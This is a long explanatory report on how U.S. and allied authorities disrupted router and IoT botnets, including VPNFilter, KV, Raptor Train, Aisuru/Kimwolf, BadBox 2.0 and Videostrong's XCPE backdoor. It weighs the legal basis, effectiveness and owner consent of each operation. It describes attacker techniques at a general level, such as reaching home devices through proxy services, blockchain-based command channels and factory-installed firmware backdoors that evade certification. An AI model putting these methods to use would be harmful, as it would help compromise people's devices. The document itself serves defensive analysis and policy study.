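Researchers estimated that VPNFilter had infected at least 500,000 routers and storage devices in 54 countries, including models from Linksys, MikroTik, Netgear and TP-Link (HotHardware, *FBI Seizes Russian Botnet After VPNFilter Malware Infects 500K Routers Worldwide*). The Justice Department attributed the botnet to the Sofacy Group, also called APT28, which researchers believe to be Russian. New infections jumped on 8 May 2018, nearly all of them in Ukraine, according to research by Cisco's security team, Talos, reported by Snopes (2018). CyberScoop's *FBI shuts down domain behind Russian ‘VPNFilter’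 botnet* suggested that the operators might be preparing an attack there.

McKeown swore his affidavit on 22 May, and the FBI seized the domain the next day, nine months after agents had collected the router. His legal basis was forfeiture law, which lets the government take property used to commit computer crimes. The property was the domain name, so the order went to VeriSign, which runs the .com registry, and the FBI didn't have to touch anybody's router. VeriSign pointed the domain at FBI servers, creating a sinkhole that recorded the IP addresses of infected devices but not the content of their traffic. Shadowserver passed the addresses to internet providers and national response teams.

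The Justice Department then asked owners to reboot their routers and storage devices. A reboot wiped the second program and made the first one request a replacement. That request could reach the FBI's server and reveal the device's address. The department admitted that rebooted devices would remain open to reinfection, but it wanted to find as many infected devices as possible before the operators learned of the weakness in their system. The plan depended on a very large number of people rebooting their devices, and some routers were still infected two years later.

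VPNFilter's operators might also have been able to disable the routers themselves. McKeown wrote that the second program in router malware typically lets an attacker delete files and potentially destroy the device's file system, which could leave a router unable to start. He was describing router malware in general, but the Justice Department listed "destructive or disruptive attacks" among the botnet's possible uses. Neither reported that the group had destroyed any devices. An operator with this ability could cut off hundreds of thousands of households by breaking their routers, and defenders would have no flood of traffic to filter and no connection through which to send a repair. A robot whose onboard computer an intruder had wiped could not be repaired remotely either.

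### KV: deleting malware from privately owned routers

In a later operation against Cyclops Blink, a Russian botnet of thousands of devices, the FBI removed malware from the devices that the operators used to control the rest. Owners of the other devices still had to repair them themselves. In the KV botnet operation, the FBI changed the ordinary bots too.

The KV botnet hid the intrusions of Volt Typhoon, a group that the U.S. government says works for the Chinese state. The group broke into American communications, energy, transport and water networks, and then FBI director Christopher Wray said it was preparing to cause real-world harm in a conflict. The American part of KV consisted of hundreds of home and small-office routers, nearly all old Cisco and NetGear models that no longer received security updates. The United States and four allies had warned in May 2023 that Volt Typhoon was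 working through hacked routers. A magistrate judge in Houston signed a warrant for the cleanup on 6 December 2023, and the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking* made the operation public on 31 January 2024.

The KV warrant would have been hard to get ten years earlier. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure generally let a magistrate judge issue search warrants only for property in the judge's own district. In 2013 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, which later approved the KV warrant, refused a warrant to remotely search a computer whose location investigators didn't know (*In re Warrant to Search a Target Computer at Premises Unknown*). Since 2016 a single judge has been able to authorise a remote search of damaged computers if they are in five or more districts. The Congressional Research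 Service's *Disrupting Botnets* traces the change to a complaint that large botnets could require action in all 94 federal districts at once.

Rule 41 lets a judge authorise searches and seizures, but it has no category for repairs. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* therefore presents the clean-up as a seizure. The hackers had installed malware without permission, which counts as damage under the computer-crime law. They had then used the routers for further break-ins, which made the routers instruments of crime that the government may seize. The FBI would seize the hundreds of routers remotely, by deleting the malware and cutting their links to the hackers, rather than collect them from people's homes.

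The FBI used the botnet's own control system to do this. Only infected routers would answer its commands, so the FBI could list them without searching any others. The agents then sent commands that made the malware delete itself and blocked the traffic that would have reconnected the routers to the botnet.

The warrant had several limits:

- It covered only infected Cisco and NetGear routers in the United States.
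- The FBI could collect addresses and connection details, but not the content of anyone's traffic.
- Agents had 14 days to carry out the operation.
- They would install no software and would leave any other malware on the router alone.
- They could wait up to 60 days before notifying the owners.

The FBI had proposed most of these limits itself. It also told the judge that it had tested the deletion on every type of Cisco and NetGear router it had found in the botnet.

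Restarting a cleaned router removed the FBI's blocks and left the original weakness open. A restart also removed KV from an infected router, as it did Mirai, and the government had asked owners to reboot in 2018 to disrupt VPNFilter. The agents could have looked for a more durable change, but a temporary one was easier to defend in court because owners could reverse it. The Justice Department advised people to replace the routers.

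In December 2023, Black Lotus Labs, the research unit of the network operator Lumen, described KV as four clusters of devices. By June 2026, it considered the main cluster, which carried the hackers' traffic, largely defunct. Another cluster, JDY, which scanned for targets, had shrunk to about 650 devices in January 2024 but then grew to more than 1,500. It had once consisted of only two Cisco router models, but now included equipment from at least seven makers. Most of its devices were in the United States, and most of the addresses it scanned belonged to the U.S. military and associated organisations.

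The operation therefore seems to have worked against its target cluster, although the public disclosure in the same weeks may have contributed. JDY's growth shows that the hackers could find other devices, including types the warrant had not covered, but it doesn't show that they hijacked the cleaned routers again.

### Raptor Train: a company and its customers

Raptor Train, which included routers, cameras, video recorders and storage devices, was much larger than the American part of KV. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* put it at more than 200,000 devices in September 2024, and SecurityWeek gave an estimate of 260,000 over four years. Fewer devices were under control at any one time. Black Lotus Labs (2024) measured a peak of just over 60,000 in June 2023.

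The Justice Department identified the operator of Raptor Train as Integrity Technology Group, a publicly traded company in Beijing. Its customers could log in to an online application, choose hijacked devices and pick commands from a menu. The FBI also attributed to the company the intrusions by Flax Typhoon, a group that had attacked government agencies, universities and manufacturers in Taiwan and elsewhere.

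Lumen's Black Lotus Labs identified Raptor Train in July 2023, and the FBI acted about 14 months later. With a court's approval, the FBI took over the operator's servers and used them to send disabling commands to the malware. Lumen also null-routed traffic to the botnet's known servers. Someone tried to stop the clean-up with a DDoS attack on the systems the FBI was using for it. The attack failed, but it showed that a clean-up server can need as much protection as any other target. A defender who loses control partway through could leave some devices infected and the operator warned.

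The Justice Department reported that the commands had not affected the devices' normal functions. It did not claim to have fixed the flaws the hackers had used to get in. It promised to notify American owners through their internet providers, but did not announce a similar notice for owners abroad.

### The operations of 2026

The latest comparable router clean-up is Operation Masquerade, which the Justice Department announced on 7 April 2026. Since at least 2024, a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, had been breaking into TP-Link routers. The hackers changed which server the routers used to translate website names into addresses. They could then send selected users to imitations of services such as Microsoft's webmail and collect their passwords.

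The FBI sent routers in more than 23 states commands that collected evidence, restored the setting and closed the route the hackers had used. An owner can reverse the changes with a factory reset or through the router's settings page. The department did not list a restart among the ways to undo them, so the protection probably lasts longer than it did in the KV cleanup.

The Justice Department also calls this unit APT28 and Sofacy, the names it had used for the operators of VPNFilter. According to the department, the FBI had already removed the unit from a separate network of hundreds of routers in January 2024. The group has evidently kept using other people's routers after losing a botnet.

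| Operation | Devices | From discovery to action | Legal basis | What officials changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPNFilter, May 2018 | At least 500,000 worldwide | 9 months | Forfeiture warrant | The operators' domain name |
| KV, December 2023 | Hundreds of U.S. routers | About 6 months from the first public warning | Rule 41 warrant | Malware on the routers, with temporary blocks |
| Raptor Train, September 2024 | More than 200,000 worldwide | 14 months | Court order | Malware on the devices, through the operator's servers |
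| Masquerade, April 2026 | Routers in more than 23 states | Unknown; hijacking began by 2024 | Court order | Router settings |

In August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) returned to domain seizures, this time against QScan and QTRouter, which a group employed by a company in Nanjing used to find vulnerable devices and route Chinese hackers' traffic through them. The Hacker News (2026) reported that both stopped working because the seized domains were built into them. But Uren (2026) pointed out in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* that they were only two parts of a larger system, and he calls the pattern a "discover, disrupt, rebuild, and hack cycle". The cycle is also slow, since KV had been active for almost two years and Raptor Train for more than four when the FBI acted. The FBI still deletes malware remotely in other kinds of cases. In November 2026 Phillips (2026)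 reported in *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks* that malware had been removed from more than 100 servers in a ransomware investigation.

### Changing a device without asking its owner

The first reason to clean routers before telling their owners is that the owners don't know their routers are infected. In the KV case, an FBI agent argued that telling them early would also alert the hackers, who could change the malware or destroy evidence. The routers' makers couldn't help because they had stopped issuing updates. The FBI had already tried asking owners to act in the VPNFilter case. After Masquerade, the FBI's Brett Leatherman said that "sounding the alarm wasn't enough" given the scale of the threat. These botnets mostly endanger people other than the routers' owners, so an owner who refuses a clean-up leaves others exposed.

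Even with a warrant, a clean-up can take months. PlugX, a spying program on Windows computers, received commands from a server that French police had gained access to. The FBI could send its deletion command only when an infected computer contacted that server, and many were often switched off or offline. The FBI obtained its first 14-day warrant in August 2024. By December, according to its *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, it had sent the command to thousands of addresses and was requesting a ninth warrant. It wanted to keep the operation secret until 11 January 2025, so the owner of a computer cleaned at the start may have waited more than four months to be told.

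The delay in telling owners is part of the case against these operations. An owner who doesn't know about an operation can't refuse it, and can't connect a fault that appears the same week with what the FBI did. The Justice Department's assurances that nothing broke therefore rest largely on its own tests, which can't include every combination of settings that people have at home. For Masquerade, MIT Lincoln Laboratory helped with the testing, a useful outside check. iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* also reported that the FBI had entered the routers by the same remote access method as the GRU. A warrant makes the FBI's entry lawful, but the owner still hasn't consented to it.

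Liability is the least developed part of these court-ordered cleanups. The KV and PlugX affidavits contain promises about testing and notice, but no arrangement for compensating an owner whose device fails. That may matter little for an old router, which is cheap to replace, unless a business depends on it.

The courts have not treated the owner's consent as necessary. The KV affidavit relied on *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily*, in which the Supreme Court held in 1978 that police may get a warrant to search the property of someone they don't suspect of any crime. In that case, officers had searched a newspaper's offices for evidence. Changing how an innocent person's equipment works goes further, and the FBI justifies it by calling the change a seizure. This is a reasonable reading of the rule, since the committee that drafted the 2016 amendment expected investigators to install software on victims'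 computers, which is more intrusive than deleting malware.

Judges have instead limited the scope of these operations. In 2017 a court in Alaska let the FBI cut computers off from Kelihos, an older botnet, but barred it from capturing any content or blocking a computer's access to the internet. The warrant accompanies Peterson (2017), *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41*. Such a condition protects the owner's use of the device, and it would be much harder to write for a machine that moves.

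The process still leaves owners little room to object. The judge hears only from the government, usually under seal, and the Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that a judge who finds probable cause must issue the warrant. Probable cause concerns evidence of a crime, so it is largely up to the FBI to consider whether the proposed fix is safe and whether most owners would want it. The KV operation had a good case for acting without consent, because the commands reached only infected routers, the FBI had tested them on each type, and a restart undid them. The case is weaker for more lasting changes, and an owner who must do a factory reset to reverse one needs to know that it happened.

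## Aisuru and Kimwolf: what the March 2026 seizure changed

On 19 March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, which together had hijacked more than three million devices. The botnets belonged to criminals who sold DDoS attacks and access to home internet connections, whereas the FBI's router clean-ups mostly targeted foreign spies. The Americans seized domains and servers but announced no clean-up of the devices, so the operation is a test of what happens when operators lose their command servers and the devices stay vulnerable.

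### Aisuru

XLab, a Chinese security company, first saw Aisuru in August 2024, during a DDoS attack on the services that distribute the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*. The attackers hit hundreds of servers in 13 regions and timed the floods for peak playing hours. XLab's researchers write in APNIC's *Botnets never die* (2025) that the operators stopped in September, after XLab exposed the botnet, and returned with new versions in October and November.

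In May 2025 a flood of about 6.3 Tbps hit KrebsOnSecurity, ten times the size of the Mirai attack on the same site in 2016. It was brief and looked like a test.

Aisuru grew quickly after the authorities removed a competitor. In August 2025 prosecutors charged an Oregon man with running Rapper Bot, a botnet for hire whose attacks averaged two to three Tbps, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Oregon man charged with administering “Rapper Bot” DDoS-for-hire Botnet*. Chris Formosa of Lumen's Black Lotus Labs told CyberScoop that the seizure and the arrest had paved the way for Aisuru. According to Lumen data summarised in FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets* (2026), Aisuru averaged about 50,000 active bots a day before this growth and 200,000 a few weeks later. The timing supports Formosa's explanation, but Aisuru's operators were also finding new ways into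 devices. Cloudflare mentions an alleged compromise of a supplier's device software.

Aisuru's IP addresses changed so fast that Cloudflare did not expect blocking them to work for long. In early October 2025, however, the share of attack traffic from addresses that Cloudflare had seen before rose from 43 to nearly 87 per cent within ten days. Cloudflare took this as evidence that the operators now had a stable core of bots. Some of the rise may be due to how it was counted, because the list of known addresses grows every day.

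Fast turnover is less of a problem for internet providers, who can look up which customer had an address at a given time. Cloudflare sends providers a free list of attacking addresses on their networks, and more than 800 networks have signed up. In October 2025 KrebsOnSecurity reported that most of Aisuru's attack traffic now came from devices on American providers such as AT&T, Comcast and Verizon. This should have made the clean-up easier, since a few companies could have reached many of the owners. It also meant the outgoing floods could disrupt those providers' own networks.

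KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that by the end of that month, Aisuru had spread to at least 700,000 devices and its operators were shifting from DDoS attacks to renting out the devices' internet connections. Renting brings in steadier money and attracts less attention than record-size attacks.

### How Kimwolf got behind the router

A residential proxy service relays its customers' traffic through devices in people's homes. Each of these devices can also reach the others on its home network, so the service has to block requests to those other devices. Benjamin Brundage, a student who founded the security company Synthient, found that many of the largest services did this badly. Kimwolf's operators could sign up as customers of such a service and reach TV boxes and photo frames that a home router normally shields from the internet.

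Many of these devices had no protection of their own because their makers had left on a maintenance interface that accepted connections without a password. Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* reports that 67 per cent of the Android devices the company examined in the network of IPIDEA, a large Chinese proxy service, were open in this way. Some were running proxy software before their owners bought them. Once a vulnerable device joined the proxy network, Kimwolf infected it within minutes.

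FastNetMon reports that Kimwolf grew by 300 per cent within days in October 2025, to about 800,000 active bots. Workplaces were exposed too, as the security company Infoblox found that nearly a quarter of its customers had at least one device in a proxy service that Kimwolf targeted, according to CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices*.

A robot vacuum is usually on the same home network as the television. Kimwolf showed that attackers can get into that network through a cheap TV box or a visitor's phone, though the vacuum's maker may assume that the router keeps them out. If the robot accepts local commands without checking who sent them, a remote attacker could send it commands too.

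Estimates of Kimwolf's size vary, partly because they cover different things. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports XLab's figures, Alaska Native News (2026) reports the prosecutors' figures, and Akamai (2026) published its own.

| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Synthient | Kimwolf devices | More than 2 million |
| Synthient | Kimwolf addresses seen in a week | About 12 million |
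| XLab | Kimwolf devices | At least 1.8 million |
| XLab | Kimwolf addresses seen in total | 2.7 million |
| U.S. prosecutors | Kimwolf devices | More than 1 million |
| Akamai | Aisuru and Kimwolf devices together | 1 to 4 million |

Synthient's two figures are compatible. By the formula that Böck and colleagues used for Mirai, 12 million addresses in a week correspond to about 2 million devices if a home keeps its address for roughly a day and a half. Qrator Labs, another protection company, reports in its *Q1 2026 DDoS, bad bots, and BGP incidents statistics and overview* (2026) that the largest DDoS botnet it follows has 13.5 million devices, up from 1.33 million a year earlier. The company may be counting addresses rather than devices, and it may be following a different botnet.

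Published accounts disagree about whether the same people ran Aisuru and Kimwolf. In January 2026 KrebsOnSecurity concluded from XLab's work that Aisuru appeared to belong to a different group, and that its own reporting had probably blamed Aisuru for some of Kimwolf's early activity. Formosa thinks that some of the same criminals ran both. Lumen found that malware samples on the operators' servers first contacted Aisuru's command servers and that later versions contacted new ones, which suggests at least a close connection. In March, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) described Kimwolf as a variant that was first spread using Aisuru.

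### The record floods

The largest attack attributed to the two botnets reached 31.4 Tbps in November 2025 and lasted 35 seconds, according to Briefly's *AISURU/Kimwolf Botnet Launches Record-Setting 31.4 Tbps DDoS Attack*. It broke a record of 29.7 Tbps, which accounts date anywhere from September to 31 October. Cloudflare blocked both attacks. In December, its customers and its own systems were the targets of a campaign that its *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* calls "The Night Before Christmas".

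A takedown can prevent later attacks but can't stop one that lasts 35 seconds, because nobody can seize a server or phone an internet provider that quickly. Cloudflare relies on automatic filtering during an attack, and notes that even a short flood can disrupt a network for hours or days.

### The takedowns before March

Lumen began blocking the two botnets' command servers in early October 2025. By January it had null-routed more than 550 of them, over four a day. In several cases the botnets' operators had new servers running within hours. Some of the later blocks seem to have been more disruptive, since traffic to the botnets' malware distribution servers jumped afterwards. FastNetMon's account suggests the operators were rushing to update their bots before they lost them. Network operators blocked the distribution servers as well.

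In December, defenders took down Kimwolf's domains twice. Brundage watched the botnet recover from a recent takedown, growing from almost nothing to two million bots in a couple of days. The operators had gone back through IPIDEA's proxy network to reinfect the devices there. An operator can easily recover from this kind of takedown if the devices are still open and easy to find.

Brundage also tried to close the route the operators used to find the devices. On 17 December he privately warned 11 proxy companies, many of them resellers of IPIDEA's service. IPIDEA told him on 25 December that it had closed the gap, which it blamed on an old testing module. Synthient was still detecting new versions of the attack two days later and dates the fix to 28 December. IPIDEA now blocks access to other devices on the home network. Another company, Oxylabs, also changed its service but said it had found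 no sign that Kimwolf had used it.

Synthient published its findings on 2 January 2026, after the private warning had led to the main repair in 11 days. The repair did not make the TV boxes themselves safer, but it removed the easiest way to reach millions of them. It probably slowed Kimwolf more than losing its domains had, although there is no published bot count to confirm this. In March, KrebsOnSecurity judged that the disclosure had "helped curtail Kimwolf's spread somewhat".

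The disclosure also led to several other botnets that copied Kimwolf's method and competed for the same devices. iTnews' *AI data hunger feeding a shadowy proxy ecosystem* reports that Google separately took action against IPIDEA's network. It is therefore hard to say how much of any later change was due to the police.

### The seizures and the arrest

The seizure warrants of 19 March came from a U.S. Defense Department criminal investigation, because some of the floods had hit military networks. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) lists more than 200,000 attack commands from Aisuru, more than 90,000 from JackSkid, more than 25,000 from Kimwolf and more than 1,000 from Mossad. Kimwolf's count looks low for such a large botnet, but Kimwolf was younger than Aisuru, and its operators also earned money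 from proxies and from installing other companies' software on the bots.

The department said the operation was intended to prevent further infections and to limit or eliminate the botnets' ability to attack. It did not say how many bots had lost contact with their operators. Zach Edwards of Infoblox told CyberScoop it was a bad day for serious criminals, but he also called the cycle of hijacked devices and new botnets a "merry-go-round".

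On the same day, Canadian police searched the Ottawa home of Jacob Butler, whom KrebsOnSecurity had publicly identified in February as Kimwolf's operator. American prosecutors charged him on 10 April, and police in Ontario arrested him on 20 May. The U.S. complaint charges him with one count of aiding and abetting computer intrusion, which carries up to ten years in prison. He also faces charges in Canada. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), prosecutors linked him to Kimwolf through IP addresses, online accounts, transactions and messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. KrebsOnSecurity's sources named a 15-year-old in Germany as the other main suspect.

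Helping the investigators was risky. The complaint accuses Butler of ordering a "swatting" attack on Brundage, a false emergency call meant to send armed police to someone's home. KrebsOnSecurity's reporter was also harassed. Much of the response to Kimwolf depended on a few such people, who had no police protection, and Brundage was still taking exams.

### Did the large floods stop?

These botnets were best known for attacks above 1 Tbps. Cloudflare reports that it blocked 935 network-layer attacks of that size in the first half of 2026. Of these, 805 came in the second quarter, up 519 per cent from 130 in the first. The count fell to 251 in the third quarter.

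| Quarter of 2026 | Attacks above 1 Tbps | Average per day | Days after the seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 130 | 1.4 | 12 of 90 |
| April–June | 805 | 8.8 | all |
| July–September | 251 | 2.7 | all |

Cloudflare writes that the drop in the third quarter is "possibly a reflection" of the action against the four botnets. The count fell by 69 per cent, but from a peak that came after the seizure. The third-quarter count is still nearly twice that of the first quarter, most of which came before the seizure. If losing the command servers had quickly reduced the number of large floods, the drop should have appeared in April to June.

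The rise doesn't prove that the seizure failed either. The low first quarter may reflect the null-routing, the proxy companies' repairs and Google's action, in which case the seizure hit botnets that were already weakened. Rivals may then have picked up the devices the four botnets lost, as Aisuru seems to have done after the Rapper Bot case. This would explain a surge in the spring, but Cloudflare does not say which botnets launched the 805 attacks, and nobody knows how many there would have been without the seizure.

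Cloudflare also reported a shift from botnet floods to reflection in the first half of the year, which further complicates the comparison. Floods using CLDAP reflection, which abuses one kind of directory server, grew by 580 per cent in the second quarter and then almost disappeared in the third. If many of the largest floods used this method, its rise and collapse could explain much of the pattern without any change in the four botnets. Cloudflare gives the methods only for all network-layer attacks together, so its figures don't show how many of the largest floods used CLDAP.

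Its evidence for the move away from botnets is also weaker than it looks, because most of the growth it cites is in DNS floods, which rose from 25.7 to 40 per cent of network-layer attacks. Cloudflare defines a DNS flood as an attack in which a botnet sends requests straight to the victim's servers, so some of the supposed move was to another botnet method.

Other police actions followed the March seizure. In April authorities in 21 countries acted against DDoS-for-hire services in Operation PowerOFF, taking down 53 domains and arresting four people. The U.S. Justice Department said that at least one of the services whose domains it helped seize that month had worked with Kimwolf. Cloudflare's traffic peaked in April, and the company suggests that PowerOFF may have caused the later decline. It tentatively attributes the third-quarter drop to a different police action. Butler's arrest in May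 is a third possible cause, and it came closer to the summer drop than the March seizure did.

Floods of other sizes did not become rarer. Cloudflare blocked 18.2 million network-layer attacks in the third quarter, compared with 23.2 million in the first half of the year. Nearly all of them were small attacks of the kind that customers of DDoS-for-hire services typically order.

Other companies' figures give little sign of a lasting drop in the spring. Vercara (2026) had its busiest day of March on the 30th, eleven days after the seizure. Almost all of the 295 attacks it counted that day were on one financial company, which shows how much a single victim can shift such statistics. StormWall's *AI Changes the Game* (2026) reports that botnet attacks in the second quarter, which began less than two weeks after the seizure, were up 116 per cent on a year earlier, the fastest growth of any category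 the company tracks. But a year earlier Kimwolf did not exist and Aisuru had not yet had its autumn growth, so the comparison can't show whether attacks fell between March and April. In July, StormWall recorded attacks above 2.5 Tbps in the Middle East and suspected that someone was testing a new botnet, according to ITEdgeNews' *StormWall Detects Sophisticated 2.56 Tbps DDoS Attacks, Warns of Emerging Next-Generation Botnet* (2026). All these companies sell protection against DDoS attacks, and each sees only the attacks on its own customers.

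None of these counts covers the proxy business, in which bots relay strangers' traffic. Relaying doesn't add to the number of floods, so the operators could have kept many devices and used them more quietly.

### A command channel with no registrar

In August 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a version of Kimwolf that would be much harder to take down. Most botnets that use domain names are vulnerable to court orders, which registrars, the companies that manage the names, must obey. The new version looks up its command server in the Ethereum Name Service, a directory stored on a blockchain. Thousands of computers hold copies, and no registrar can change or remove an entry. If the lookup fails, the bot turns to a server on the Tor network, which hides the server's location.

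Unit 42's *Kimwolf v7* says that the developers built this version in response to the December 2025 takedowns. Unit 42 found it on 3 February, more than six weeks before the March seizure, so it is evidence that the operators had learned from earlier takedowns, not that they rebuilt after this one. The 22 command servers that Unit 42 traced, all in Saint Petersburg, were last seen on the same date. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* describes the botnet as running the new code months after the seizure, but Unit 42 published no sightings from after March to confirm this.

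Defenders can exploit weaknesses in the directory. Its entries are public, so researchers can watch for a new address and ask network operators to null-route it. The bots also reach the blockchain through a handful of public services. Unit 42 advises organisations to look for TV boxes that contact these services, since a TV box would rarely need to, but not to block the services outright, because they have legitimate users. Null-routing each new address would return defenders to the situation of late 2025, when Lumen blocked several servers a day and the operators replaced them.

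Whoever holds the private key that controls the directory entry can redirect the bots. Canadian police seized several devices from Butler's home, and the key could be on one of them, but neither the police nor the Justice Department has said so. If someone else has a copy, that person can still send the bots to a new server despite Butler's arrest.

It is also unclear who made the new version. Unit 42 assumes that the same people operate Aisuru and Kimwolf and treats the new code as their work. CyberScoop says it could also come from a new group using Kimwolf's reputation. It also reports that Canada has extradited the suspect to the United States, so if the botnet is still receiving orders, someone else is probably giving them.

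The new version also no longer contains any code for breaking into devices. Unit 42 infers that the operators now use separate programs to infect devices, and that Kimwolf only attacks and relays traffic. If so, seizing the command servers would leave the programs that recruit new bots untouched. The new version can also send floods of web requests that closely imitate those of the Chrome browser, which makes them harder to filter. Such floods don't appear in the count of attacks above 1 Tbps, so a switch to them could make a botnet seem to shrink. Cloudflare's figures show no sign of a general switch. The company blocked 14.4 trillion malicious web requests in the third quarter, slightly below the quarterly average for the first half of the year.

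## BadBox 2.0 and XCPE: devices infected before sale

Kimwolf's operators had to get past the home router to reach TV boxes. Other criminals avoid that problem by getting malware onto a device before anyone buys it, so it becomes a bot as soon as its owner connects it. In November 2026 Google accused a manufacturer of doing this to its own products.

### Infection before the first use

A cheap TV box usually passes through several companies. One may design and assemble it, another may supply part of the software, and a third may put its brand on the case. The factory copies the same firmware, the built-in software that starts and runs the device, onto every unit, so anyone who can alter that firmware can infect every box of the model. The botnet then grows as fast as shops sell the boxes, and its operator never has to scan for devices to infect.

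The usual defences do little against malware installed before sale. A strong password doesn't help because the attacker doesn't need to log in. The home router doesn't block the connection because the device itself opens it. Security updates fix accidental flaws, and they come from the maker or its supplier, either of which may have added the malware. Restarting a device removes Mirai, but malware stored in the firmware loads again. A factory reset doesn't remove it either, because it returns the device to its original, infected state.

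Claremont Graduate University (2025) summarises three ways devices joined the BadBox 2.0 botnet of more than a million devices. Some left the factory with the backdoor, a hidden means of remote control, already installed. Others downloaded it from a command server when first started. The rest were infected when their owners unknowingly installed it with an app from an unofficial app store. A careful owner could avoid only the third route. Devices that download the backdoor when first started are also hard for a shop or testing laboratory to catch, because they may look clean until they go online.

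### BadBox and its return

The first BadBox was discovered in 2023, in cheap devices running the open-source version of Android. In December 2024 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) ordered internet providers with more than 100,000 customers to redirect the traffic of BadBox devices to a sinkhole. The BSI estimated that up to 30,000 devices in Germany were infected, including digital picture frames and media players.

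The German order suited this kind of botnet well because it required no access to the devices, and the providers could look up and warn the affected customers. The BSI said the devices posed no acute danger as long as the sinkhole stayed in place. But the malware remained in the firmware, and the order did not cover devices in other countries.

BadBox 2.0 appeared within months. In June 2025 the FBI warned that criminals were entering home networks through devices they had infected before sale or during set-up. It advised people to look for warning signs, such as a device that requires its owner to switch off Google Play Protect, Android's built-in malware scanner, and to consider disconnecting suspicious devices. As with VPNFilter, success depended on many people following advice, but this time following it could mean giving up the device.

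The following month, Google sued 25 unnamed people or organisations in China, accusing them of running BadBox 2.0 and its proxy infrastructure (The Hacker News, 2026). Google estimated that the botnet had more than 10 million devices, ten times the researchers' earlier figure. The two estimates came from different organisations and may not have covered the same devices, so the difference is poor evidence that the botnet grew.

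A lawsuit against unidentified defendants abroad is unlikely to bring anyone to trial, but it can lead to a court order that gives a company more power over the domains and servers a botnet uses. The order does not clean the infected boxes. A year later, Google (2026) still cited BadBox 2.0 as an example of the large botnets for which it had found proxy software.

### XCPE

In late October 2026, Google and its partners cut off another botnet, XCPE, which had enrolled more than 1.3 million TV boxes. Google's threat intelligence group concluded "with high confidence" in *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2 November 2026) that Videostrong Technology, a manufacturer in Shenzhen, had developed and run the backdoor for profit. Videostrong makes TV boxes under its own name and for other brands. Investigators also found the malware in telehealth devices, karaoke machines and digital signs.

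Manufacturers must pass Google's security tests before they can sell certified Android devices. *Google bans Videostrong over backdoor it built into 1.3 million TV boxes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Videostrong passed by disguising its code and loading the malicious part only after a device first started up. Some of the infected models therefore had Google's certification, which BadBox devices typically lacked, so people who followed the common advice to buy a certified box could still have bought an infected one.

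The backdoor switched off Play Protect's app checks and could then install software without the owner noticing. The FBI's warning sign would not have helped, because the box never had to ask its owner to turn the checks off. Muncaster (2026), in *Police and Tech Firms Team Up to Dismantle XCPE Botnet*, reports that infected devices received commands through a message broker, as many networked robots do.

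Google saw the operators take live screenshots, send keystrokes and copy account details. The backdoor could also map the home network, so it could have found other devices there, including robots. However, most of the recorded activity was the more routine work of installing, removing and configuring add-on programs, according to *Preloaded backdoors and residential proxies on home Android TV boxes* (2026).

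Several companies helped to analyse XCPE. Two of them, TrendAI (part of Trend Micro) and Synthient (which had investigated Kimwolf), published their own counts. The Hacker News' *Google Disrupts 1.3 Million-Device Android Botnet* (2026) gives both.

| Source | What it counted | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Devices with the XCPE backdoor | More than 1.3 million |
| TrendAI | Devices with the backdoor, 3 June to 1 October 2026 | 1,472,554, across 206 models |
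| Synthient | Models seen in the campaign | 182 |
| Google | Further devices that its action should cut off | At least 10 million |

Synthient's Benjamin Brundage called the 1.3 million figure "highly conservative". TrendAI also regards its count as a minimum. Its figures average about 7,000 devices per model, so withdrawing one or two models from sale would probably have achieved little. Malaysia, Brazil, Iraq, Mexico and Taiwan had the most infections. Germany had between 26,000 and 42,000, roughly as many as the BSI found in the BadBox case two years earlier.

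The 10 million devices are a separate group, and many of them do not run Android. Criminals who bought access from Videostrong also spread their malware in other ways, and Google took down the domains that controlled it. Google estimated that this would cut off 10 million devices from their operators, but the devices remain infected.

### The case against Videostrong

Google ruled out a rogue employee or a mistake as the source of the backdoor because it had found the malware in many models and brands over several years, with dedicated servers and settings that kept changing to avoid detection. TechSpot's *Cheap Android TV boxes came with malware* (2026) dates the first version to 2024 and reports that Videostrong later rebuilt it so that several criminal customers could use it at once.

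This is strong evidence that people who could alter the firmware ran a lasting business. It is less clear to outsiders that those people must have been acting for the company, and no court has tested Google's conclusion. Videostrong had not replied to The Record or The Register when they published.

It can also be hard for a buyer to tell who made a box. The Motion Picture Association, the Hollywood studios' trade group, worked with Synthient to buy popular boxes and take them apart. Synthient found Videostrong's malware in boxes sold under the MECOOL brand. Krebs (2026), in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*, describes MECOOL as a brand of Skyworth, a publicly traded Chinese company, while TechSpot treats one MECOOL model as a Videostrong product.

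MECOOL's sales took off after a YouTube channel with nearly 17 million subscribers endorsed it in 2023. If TechSpot's date is right, the endorsement came before XCPE existed. So a reviewer could have tested the box thoroughly and found nothing wrong, and buyers of the same brand a year or two later could still have received an infected one.

### The trade in home connections

Videostrong sold criminals the right to install their own programs on the boxes. Some of these programs faked views of online advertisements, but most made the box part of a residential proxy service. Google found proxy programs from as many as three companies on a single device, so several services could sell the same household's connection at once.

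Proxy customers pay for connections that work, so an operator has a reason to keep the boxes running. An owner whose films keep freezing may throw the box away, and the operator then loses the income from that household. The internet provider may also notice a box used in a large flooding attack, while relayed traffic is easier to miss. Google lists no symptoms that an XCPE owner could see. A botnet of this kind may therefore last for years without the failures that lead investigators to other botnets.

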